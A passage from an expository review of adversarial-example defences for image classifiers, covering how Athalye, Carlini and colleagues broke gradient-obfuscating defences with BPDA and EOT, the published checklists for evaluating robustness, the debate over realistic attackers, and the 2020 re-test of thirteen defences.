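| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples from an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

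Six of the defences have an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8 pixel levels, and cascade adversarial training has an L-infinity budget of 0.015. Input transformations and Defense-GAN have L2 budgets. The first seven defences obfuscate their gradients. Athalye and colleagues count Defense-GAN as partially broken and the other six as completely broken.

### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that is numerically unstable or has no useful derivative. Rounding colours, as Feature Squeezing does, is one such step. If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5.

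Athalye and colleagues' answer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the step that breaks the gradient. The attack runs the real g on the way forward, so the classifier sees what it would see in use. On the way back, it replaces g with a smooth stand-in. Many defences only clean up the image, so g(x) is close to x and the simplest stand-in is to leave x alone:

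∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attack computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and applies the step to the original pixel. If the gradient is positive, steps of 0.01 take the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56, where it rounds to 0.6. This 0.04 change to the pixel changes the classifier's input by 0.1.

Each of these gradients is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps than usual. Using the real g in the forward pass matters a great deal. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

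Thermometer encoding had the most impressive reported results of the shattering defences. Buckman et al. (2018) introduced it in *Thermometer Encoding* to stop networks from behaving almost linearly, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a one for each tenth that the value exceeds. Buckman et al. reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00%, the best earlier result, to 79.16%.

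PGD cannot act directly on thermometer codes, so "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" introduced an iterative attack that could, and used it for both adversarial training and testing. But this attack was weak. On a network with thermometer encoding but no adversarial training, it left accuracy at 50%, while BPDA brought the same kind of network down to 1% with half the allowed perturbation.

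Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for the code in which entry k is x − k/10, or zero if that is negative. For a pixel value of 0.66, the entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then zeros. Rounding these up gives the true code (the paper's formula rounds them down, which must be a slip). The first six entries now increase with the pixel value, so the attack adds up the classifier's gradients for those six to find which way to change the pixel.

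When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy against Buckman et al.'s attack but measured 30% against their own, well below the roughly 47% for PGD training without any encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust, probably because it had been trained on the weaker attack and not on anything like the stronger one.

Guo and colleagues' input transformations include cropping, reducing the number of colours and JPEG compression. The two strongest rebuild the image, one by dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly, the other by patching it together from pieces of clean images. These two kept accuracy above 60% in Guo and colleagues' tests. Guo and colleagues had not managed a white-box attack and attributed much of the defences' strength to randomness. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function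 standing in for the transformations, averaged over the randomness as described below, and reached their chosen target class every time.

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours are spread out inside the network. Ma and colleagues proposed it to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, but reported that a detector based on it was hard to evade. Their adaptive attack, which added a penalty for suspicious scores to the Carlini-Wagner objective, never succeeded. The gradient of that penalty moves the image relative to its current neighbours, but evading the detector may require different ones.

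Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by making high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone. The detector accepted 97% of them as ordinary images, compared with 98% of actual ordinary images. This oblivious attack, with a different confidence setting, did better than an adaptive attack that worked poorly.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify an image. The gradient depends on that choice, so a gradient from one draw may point the wrong way for the next. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 in half of the draws and −1 in the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. A single draw gives the wrong direction half the time, but the average of ten draws does so only about 5% of the time.

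Averaging is the whole of the counter-technique, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. If t is a random transformation, the attack maximises the average loss over t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

At each step the attack draws a few new transformations and averages their gradients.

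Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resize a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then place it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second in a public contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) records. The contest had 107 teams, and the organisers scored this entry against 156 attacks.

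Xie and colleagues also considered attackers who knew about the randomness. The strongest attacker tried to fool the network under 21 fixed patterns at once. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3, an ordinary ImageNet network, with the defence in place.

| Attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker using 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 2 levels | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, 10 levels | 52.4% | 32.8% |
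| DeepFool | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 62.9% |

The two most respected attacks did worst. Xie and colleagues explained that iterative attacks fit their changes too closely to the target network, so the changes stop working when the image shifts. This explanation is fair, but it describes a weakness of the attacks. Xie and colleagues judged it "computationally impossible" to attack all 12,528 patterns and treated the 21-pattern attack as a very strong test.

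An attacker can estimate the average gradient from a fresh random sample of patterns at each step. Because the patterns keep changing, the attack can only make progress with changes to the image that work for most of them, whereas with a fixed set of 21 it finds an image that fools those 21. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0% with a budget of 8 levels, slightly less than the 10 used for the original figure. They counted an image as fooling the defence only if the defence misclassified it in all ten of ten trials.

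The same approach defeated stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network with probabilities that depend on how active they are. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a numerical fault in which division by numbers close to zero made the gradients very large.

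### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The last kind of obfuscation occurs when a defence runs a long computation before classifying the image. Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change of all the stages. If each of 3,072 stages, one per pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the gradient shrinks to less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the gradient grows by a factor of about 10¹²⁷.

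PixelDefend is close to this case. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. Song and colleagues had found that such a network assigns low probabilities to adversarial examples. PixelDefend goes through the image value by value and replaces each with the most probable one within 16 levels of the original. It then passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

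Song and colleagues got their main results by attacking the classifier without the cleaning step. At a budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy was 46%. They also tried to attack the whole system by treating the cleaning as one very deep network. The gradients vanished, and after about 10 hours for 100 images, the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find. They also argued that gradient methods struggle to find probable images at all, and that the PixelCNN and the classifier would be hard to fool together because they were trained separately. They promised to release the code and welcomed attacks from other researchers.

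These obstacles don't affect an attacker who never differentiates the cleaning step. PixelDefend changes each pixel value by at most 16 levels, so the identity function approximates it reasonably well. BPDA with this approximation reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also tested PixelDefend on top of a network trained with PGD and found the combination no more robust than the network alone. Song and colleagues had reported about 70% accuracy for a similar combination, which used a network trained on one-step adversarial examples.

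Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) use a similar idea in *Defense-GAN*. Their defence relies on the generator G of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. It uses gradient descent from several random starts to look for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead. They expected the descent loop to make white-box gradient attacks difficult. In their test, the Carlini-Wagner attack, run back through the loop with no limit on the size of the change, fooled the weakest defended model on 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%.

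For such defences, Athalye and colleagues proposed a change of variables. They write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that every image it produces passes through the cleaning step unchanged. The cleaning step then drops out of the calculation. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, and the attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · loss(G(z))

The attack worked on every image. The average L2 distance rose from 1.45 on the undefended classifier to about 2.1. Generated images can therefore be adversarial too, and a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have no robustness to changes of this size.

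In the real version, gradient descent does not quite find the closest generated image, so it shifts even an image that the generator made, and the shift undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA and reduced accuracy to 55%, with changes of up to about 4.0 in L2. That is a large change on MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner had thought people might notice 3.81. The attack therefore refuted the near-perfect results of Samangouei and colleagues but did not break the defence. The defence seems to have resisted the attack because the search for z is inaccurate, which nobody had designed as protection. Its true robust accuracy is at most 55% and may be lower.

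### The two that held up

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robustness claimed in either adversarial-training paper. For PGD training they report 47%, slightly above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured. They noted that Mądry and colleagues' evaluation already included every check for obfuscated gradients they would have asked for. They also noted that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training on L-infinity examples gives only limited protection in other norms.

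Cascade adversarial training's robustness claim held up because it was modest. Na and colleagues train one network adversarially, make iterative adversarial examples on it and add these to the training data of a second network. They also penalise the second network when its internal representation of an altered image differs from that of the original. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4 levels, the resulting network scored 42.5% against an iterative attack of just five steps. They also ran the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 images and found that 15 needed a change of more than 4 levels. For a variant of the method, the count was 16.

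Athalye and colleagues give the figure as 16% in their text and 15% in their table, but the difference is not meaningful with 100 images. PGD training reaches over 70% at the same budget, so cascade training was not a competitive defence. Its inventors had nevertheless assessed its robustness accurately by running a minimum-norm attack on the defended network.

### Two defences from CVPR 2018

A few months later, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined the two white-box defences accepted at that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. Both were for ImageNet classifiers. Athalye and Carlini allowed changes of up to 4 levels, a smaller limit than in the original papers.

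Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time. The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser cleans the image with a trained network. This network is differentiable and deterministic, so an attacker can use its gradients directly. Unmodified PGD on the combined denoiser and classifier reduced accuracy to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

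The denoiser's inventors had written that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's sense. Athalye and Carlini replied that the oblivious attacker was only meant as a very weak opponent, useful for showing that some defences fail even against it. Many published defences already stopped such attacks, and any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even a black-box attacker may know which defence is running.

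### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking gradients. None of them could occur if the attacks were working properly.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can make the same move as a one-step attack and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. In Xie and colleagues' table, the fast gradient sign method left 32.8% accuracy and the Carlini-Wagner attack 62.9%. The comparison is not quite fair, since the Carlini-Wagner attack also made smaller changes, but the gap should have prompted a stronger iterative attack.

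2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and has the gradients as well. If the gradients make the attack worse, they are misleading. Adversarial examples made on another network cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, while Buckman et al.'s white-box attack left it at 80%.

3. Attacks with no limit on the change do not always succeed. Such an attacker could swap the image for a picture of something else, so the true robust accuracy is zero. Defense-GAN showed this sign when an unlimited attack fooled at most 30% of images. Mądry and colleagues caught a related error in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method with ε at 0.7. Anyone allowed to change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square.

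4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Random changes are a very inefficient way to search, for the reasons Goodfellow and colleagues gave. If 100,000 or more random points within the budget include an adversarial example and the gradient attack found none, the gradient was no help.

5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one. Xie and colleagues' results for an adversarially trained network without their defence show the problem: its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 84.4% to 90.2% as the budget grew from 2 levels to 10.

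A sign of this kind shows that the attack is failing, but the defence may still have some value. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training still had 30% accuracy after the re-test. Athalye and colleagues also warn that the list may not catch every case of masking, and it does not cover tests that attack the wrong model. The Guided Denoiser, for example, had usable gradients, but its inventors computed gradients through the classifier alone, without the denoiser.

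## What a defence must show: the written requirements of 2018 and 2019

The researchers who broke these defences also wrote down what they had wanted the original papers to include. Athalye and colleagues ended their re-test by demanding a realistic threat model, a specific claim that others can test, and an attack designed for the defence. Carlini published a longer list online the same year, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a full paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Two of its nine authors, Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow, had co-written defences that some of their co-authors had broken.

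The paper's checklist has 25 entries. Some cover flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation and others matter only for certain defences, but each would have exposed the mistake in several published evaluations. The first entry is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the entries neither necessary nor sufficient, since adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defences of the time, does not meet them all, and a useless defence could meet every one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later showed that an evaluation can look careful and still be badly wrong.

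### A claim that someone could refute

The designer of a defence first has to state what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might give the attacker or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training method and data, the random choices the defence makes when it runs, and the ability to send queries. They accept that some of these can be withheld, but a convincing threat model at least lets the attacker know the architecture and training method, and send queries.

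This requirement exposes defences that fail once the attacker knows how they work. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a network that adds one fixed, secret list of numbers to its output. An attacker can work out the list by comparing the output with what the network should have produced. A defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each image, provided the attacker knows how it draws them.

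A claim of robustness needs to state an accuracy, a norm, a budget and a level of access. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full white-box access. The 90% is invented, and is nearly twice the accuracy that the best defence in their re-test achieved on CIFAR-10 at that budget. But anyone with the model can try to refute a claim this specific, whereas they can't test a claim that a network is "more secure".

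A precise claim also limits what critics can count as a break. Suppose a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, and someone fools the model by changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, which is an L2 change of 5.5. Carlini and colleagues would call the result useful, since it shows that the defence may have little practical value, but they would not count it as a break.

### An attack built for the defence

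Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the designer has fixed every detail of the defence. The attacker uses these details and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designer then changes the defence, the test has to start again with an attack on the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the attack on the final version to held-out test data in ordinary machine learning, which gives a fair score only if nobody has tuned the model to it.

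Carlini explains the need for adaptive attacks with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone can read the message by moving the letters back 13 places. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails, but the new cipher is just as weak. A designer can defeat any fixed attack on a neural network in thousands of similarly superficial ways. Carlini adds that well over half of the 200 or more defence papers then online described defences that stopped attackers who used only existing methods, so another defence that did the same was no advance.

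The same reasoning rules out the common practice of comparing a new defence tested against old attacks with an earlier defence tested against an adaptive attack. If the new defence scores 90% and the earlier one 10%, the 80-point gap may come entirely from the attacks. Carlini and colleagues also want papers to quote corrected results. If a paper reported 99% for its defence and a later attack cut this to 80%, subsequent papers should compare against 80%.

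To meet the requirement, the tester has to attack the complete defence, adapt the loss function to it and report all the settings. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with the elastic-net attack for L1, the Carlini-Wagner attack for L2 and PGD for L-infinity. They write that DeepFool and JSMA can still be useful but need more care and are easier to get wrong. None of these attacks is good enough with its default settings, because their inventors tuned them on other models. The tester should work out why a defence might stop an attack from working properly, then fix the attack.

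Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. For instance, the iterative fast gradient sign method and PGD differ little except that PGD starts from a random point, so running both adds almost nothing. They also see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and Carlini and Wagner regret not having said so in their 2017 paper on detectors.

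*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) broke a newer defence and repeated the demand that designers try to cover every possible attack strategy before claiming robustness.

### Measured risk and true risk

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem mathematically. A model's true adversarial risk, L, is its average loss under the worst permitted change to each image, which adversarial training tries to minimise. A tester can only measure the average loss on the images an attack finds. Uesato and colleagues call this the surrogate risk, L̂, and they call the difference L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the reported accuracy minus the true robust accuracy.

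An ordinary accuracy test on a random sample may come out too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make the model look more robust than it is. Testing more images does not correct this error.

Uesato and colleagues measured this on defences that Athalye and colleagues were re-testing at about the same time. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2 levels for the other defences on ImageNet.

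| Defence | Weaker test | Accuracy | Stronger test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | One-step examples made on the undefended model | 75% | Gradient-free attack on the whole defence | 10% |
| JPEG compression | PGD examples made on the undefended model | 15% | Gradient-free attack on the whole defence | 0% |
| Guided Denoiser | Examples made on the undefended model | 75% | PGD on the whole defence | 0% |
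| Random resizing and padding | Attack on 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Attack on fresh random patterns | 1% |

The weaker test therefore overstated the Guided Denoiser's accuracy by 75 percentage points. For PixelDefend, the 10% is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues had reached with a different method, BPDA, so it is unlikely that either result came from a programming error.

They also attacked a detector that rejects images to which a PixelCNN assigns a low probability. With the threshold set to reject 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of PGD examples from an attacker unaware of it. They then added the PixelCNN's probability to the attack's objective, and the detector caught none. The PixelCNN assigned these adversarial images a higher probability than the originals.

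Before running an attack, Uesato and colleagues ask whether it would find adversarial examples if they existed. An attack that makes its examples on an undefended network may miss them, because it doesn't search for the defended network's mistakes. On this reasoning, the researchers expected the defences in the table to fail and adversarial training to hold up. All their predictions were correct, though they had chosen the cases themselves.

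### Gradient-free and transfer attacks

A gradient-free attack runs the model on slightly different images and watches how the output changes. Uesato and colleagues used one called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It draws a random pattern v with +1 or −1 for each pixel value, moves the image a small distance δ along the pattern and then against it, and estimates the gradient of the function f that it wants to reduce as

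g = v · (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / (2δ)

For example, the function f = 3x₁ − x₂ has gradient (3, −1). With the pattern (1, 1), the fraction is 2 and the estimate is (2, 2). With (1, −1), the fraction is 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient. Because δ is a finite distance, the method also works on some functions that have no useful gradient. If a defence rounds pixels to the nearest tenth, a change of 0.1 has an effect even though an infinitely small change has none.

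Carlini and colleagues ask for at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only the predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack. These attacks are mainly meant to detect gradient masking. An attack that uses the model's probabilities can fail if the defence rounds them off. A label-only attack avoids this problem but needs many more queries. Randomised defences often defeat both kinds, so a failed gradient-free attack on such a defence is poor evidence of robustness.

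Ideally, an evaluation shows that gradient-free attacks do worse than gradient attacks, both overall and on nearly every image. Uesato and colleagues found this when they tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They called this far from conclusive, but it makes serious gradient masking less likely.

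The checklist also includes the transfer test that Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2016, with more detail on how to run it. The attacker should make high-confidence examples on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, trained on the same data. The undefended version or an adversarially trained network is a good choice. Examples that fool several models at once transfer better.

### Convergence and the attacker's computing time

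An iterative attack that stops too early makes a defence look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to plot the attack's success rate against the number of steps and to check that doubling the steps does not raise the rate. Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show why this is needed, since a longer PGD run lowered accuracy.

Carlini's earlier list recommended at least 1,000 steps. According to the 2019 paper, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a budget of 8 levels usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one level each. Black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries, and a white-box attack on one defence required a million steps.

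Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down does not make a model more robust, although designers sometimes count the extra work as protection. If an adversarial example takes one second to find on one model and ten seconds on another, and the two are otherwise equal, the second model is no more robust. The adversarial example still exists, and an attacker can wait nine more seconds. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000.

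Cryptographers do rely on limits to computing power, but only when an attack would take so long that no realistic computer could finish it. Making an attack that takes seconds ten or even a thousand times slower does not meet that standard. A limit on queries is different because the owner of a live system can enforce it, for instance by blocking an account, whereas the owner cannot limit what white-box attackers do on their own computers.

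Heavy computation also makes the measurement less certain. SPSA took so much computation to run on PixelDefend that Uesato and colleagues suspected a longer attack would find more adversarial examples.

Several other checks in the 2019 paper help to tell a robust model from a faulty attack:

| Check | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Start the attack from at least ten random points near the image | If this works much better, the gradient at the original image was misleading |
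| Fix the random choices of a randomised defence | If the attack still fails, randomness is not what stops it |
| Remove the parts meant to give protection | If the model still looks robust, another part is interfering with the attack |
| Aim at each wrong class as well as running an untargeted attack | If only one kind works, the other has a poor objective for this model |
| Try any newly invented attack on a defence already known to be broken | If it fails there too, its failure on the new defence means nothing |

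### Accuracy at every budget

Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, extended until accuracy reaches 0%, because results at a single budget may happen to favour the defence. The curve shows several of the warning signs of masked gradients at once.

Minimum-norm attacks are well suited to plotting accuracy against perturbation budget, because one run gives the whole curve. Suppose the Carlini-Wagner attack fools four images at distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. Accuracy is 100% for budgets below 0.3, 75% from 0.3 to 0.5, 50% from 0.5 to 0.8, 25% from 0.8 to 1.2, and zero from 1.2 upwards. PGD, by contrast, has to run again for every budget, or search for the smallest successful budget for each image.

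A curve that levels off above 0% is a sign of a faulty attack, and so is an impossibly large distance. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the closest image with a different label is below 9, so any median distance above 9 reported for a defence must be wrong.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack can be run without a limit on the size of the change, in which case their success rate should always be 100%. The mean or median size of the change is therefore more informative, and a table of results should include it rather than give only the success rate.

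### The worst result for each image

Papers usually report one accuracy per attack, and readers tend to take the lowest as the robust accuracy. That can still be too high, because different attacks may fool different images. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on four images, all of which the model normally gets right:

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
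| 2 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

A real attacker can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works. The model withstands both attacks only on image 4, so its robust accuracy is at most 25%. It may be lower, since a third attack might fool the model on image 4. Averaging the model's accuracy under the two attacks, as DEEPSEC did, would give 62.5%.

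Both Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues ask for this per-image figure. If correct(x, a) is 1 when the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise, it is

average over x of [ min over a of correct(x, a) ]

The order of the two operations matters, since averaging first and then taking the minimum gives 50% in the example. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-image figure. Reporting per image still prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defence does better against attack A and another against attack B. Adding an attack can only lower the per-image figure or leave it unchanged, so a designer cannot improve it by adding weak attacks.

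### Ordinary accuracy, code and weights

Carlini and colleagues want every paper to report accuracy on unaltered images, because a model that gives every image the same label cannot be fooled into changing its answer but is useless. Detectors need another measure, because they can catch more adversarial examples simply by rejecting more images overall. Carlini and colleagues suggest a ROC curve, which shows how the detection rate and the share of ordinary images rejected change together as the threshold moves.

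They also ask for the code and the trained weights, which let other people find errors the designer missed. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Only four of the papers had complete code available at the time. The weights should be those of the model in the paper, since a retrained copy may behave differently. Carlini and colleagues also want a one-line command that runs the full defence on an image. Designers tend to write code for speed, but an outsider needs a simple version that is certain to be correct.

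Outside checks were rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed a new one.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

A defence could meet all these requirements and still protect against an attacker who does not exist. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the rules shared by well over fifty defence papers, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small Lp limit. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing case.

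Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything. Defence papers often mention an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

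Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by reducing accuracy on such images. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of them, compared with 4.8% for a normally trained network. An attacker choosing images at random would need about 8 tries on average against the robust network and 21 against the normal one.

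They then attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its stated limit. They fooled it on every image by changing only background pixels, by any amount, while leaving the digits readable to people. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and without access to the weights. Neither attack refutes the original claim, which covered only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. But both show that robustness within that limit is little evidence of robustness to other changes that leave a digit readable.

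Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 checklist, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and the fast gradient sign method finds them reliably on most undefended models. He wanted designers to weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks. If every attack fools the normal network, Mądry and colleagues' figures imply that the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the images.

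Goodfellow and colleagues intended small Lp changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the best solutions are trained directly on the chosen limit and do not seem to carry over. Scoring also proved difficult, because measuring Lp robustness exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Researchers had already shown 18 published defences to be weaker than reported.

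Carlini and colleagues defend Lp limits because other researchers can at least test such a narrow claim, and because a model that fails within the limits would probably fail against real attackers too. The second argument holds only if real attackers can do everything the test allows, and they may lack access to the weights or control over individual pixels.

The checklist accepts part of the criticism. A paper that claims a security benefit should model some real adversary, and one that claims general robustness should also test the defence on rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and random noise that it was not trained on. Gilmer and colleagues had similarly proposed that designers keep some kinds of transformation out of training and use them to simulate unforeseen attacks.

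Evidence from real attacks mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to the field (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Among 4,600 pages the detector was unsure about, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used an optimisation attack. But the sample excluded pages that made the detector confidently wrong, as a successful optimisation attack could.

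### Official guidance in 2025

The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues supports attack researchers' views on how to test defences. They write that the field has a history of publishing defences tested against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then break. They call for new defences to be tested against "strong adaptive attacks", and for the researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They refer readers to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and to RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, for detailed guidelines. The guide lists DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD as notable white-box attacks, but running them unchanged would not meet this standard.

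The guide names three approaches that have held up so far: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It can provide a proof that no L2 change below a certain size would alter that answer. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove facts about a network's output. All three approaches reduce accuracy, increase computing time or do both. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but point out that a proof usually covers only the images tested.

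Vassilev and colleagues also complain that results from different papers often can't be compared, because the papers use different assumptions and methods. They recommend plotting ordinary accuracy and robustness together. One defence clearly improves on another only if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other.

NIST's guidance is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, so it sets no minimum robust accuracy.

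## Thirteen defences that ran adaptive attacks and still failed, 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry report that the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences to see whether the better testing had led to robust models, and got past all thirteen using only well-known attack techniques.

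### How they chose the defences

Each of the thirteen papers had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues looked for defences that each illustrated a different idea, and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported the result for every defence they picked. All the designers supplied code, publicly or on request.

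In the table, plain percentages are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks. The budget is about 8 pixel levels unless the table gives another.

| Defence | What it does | Original result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detects images whose scores shift under noise | 71% of attacks detected | None detected |
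| Generative classifiers | Scores how well each class explains the image | Above 0% at 25 levels | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image first | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | Typically fooled by 15 pixels |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | Pulls each class towards a fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57% | Under 5% |
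| Ensemble diversity | Trains networks to disagree about wrong classes | 48% (budget 0.01) | 0% (budget 0.01) |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | Checks that half a recording gives half the transcript | Some unlimited attacks failed | All attacks succeeded |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others | About 57% | 43.9% |
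| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Drops random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a robust detector for each class | 55% | 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tests the image with noise and with an attack | About 32% of attacks succeeded in one test (budget 0.1) | 0%, none detected |

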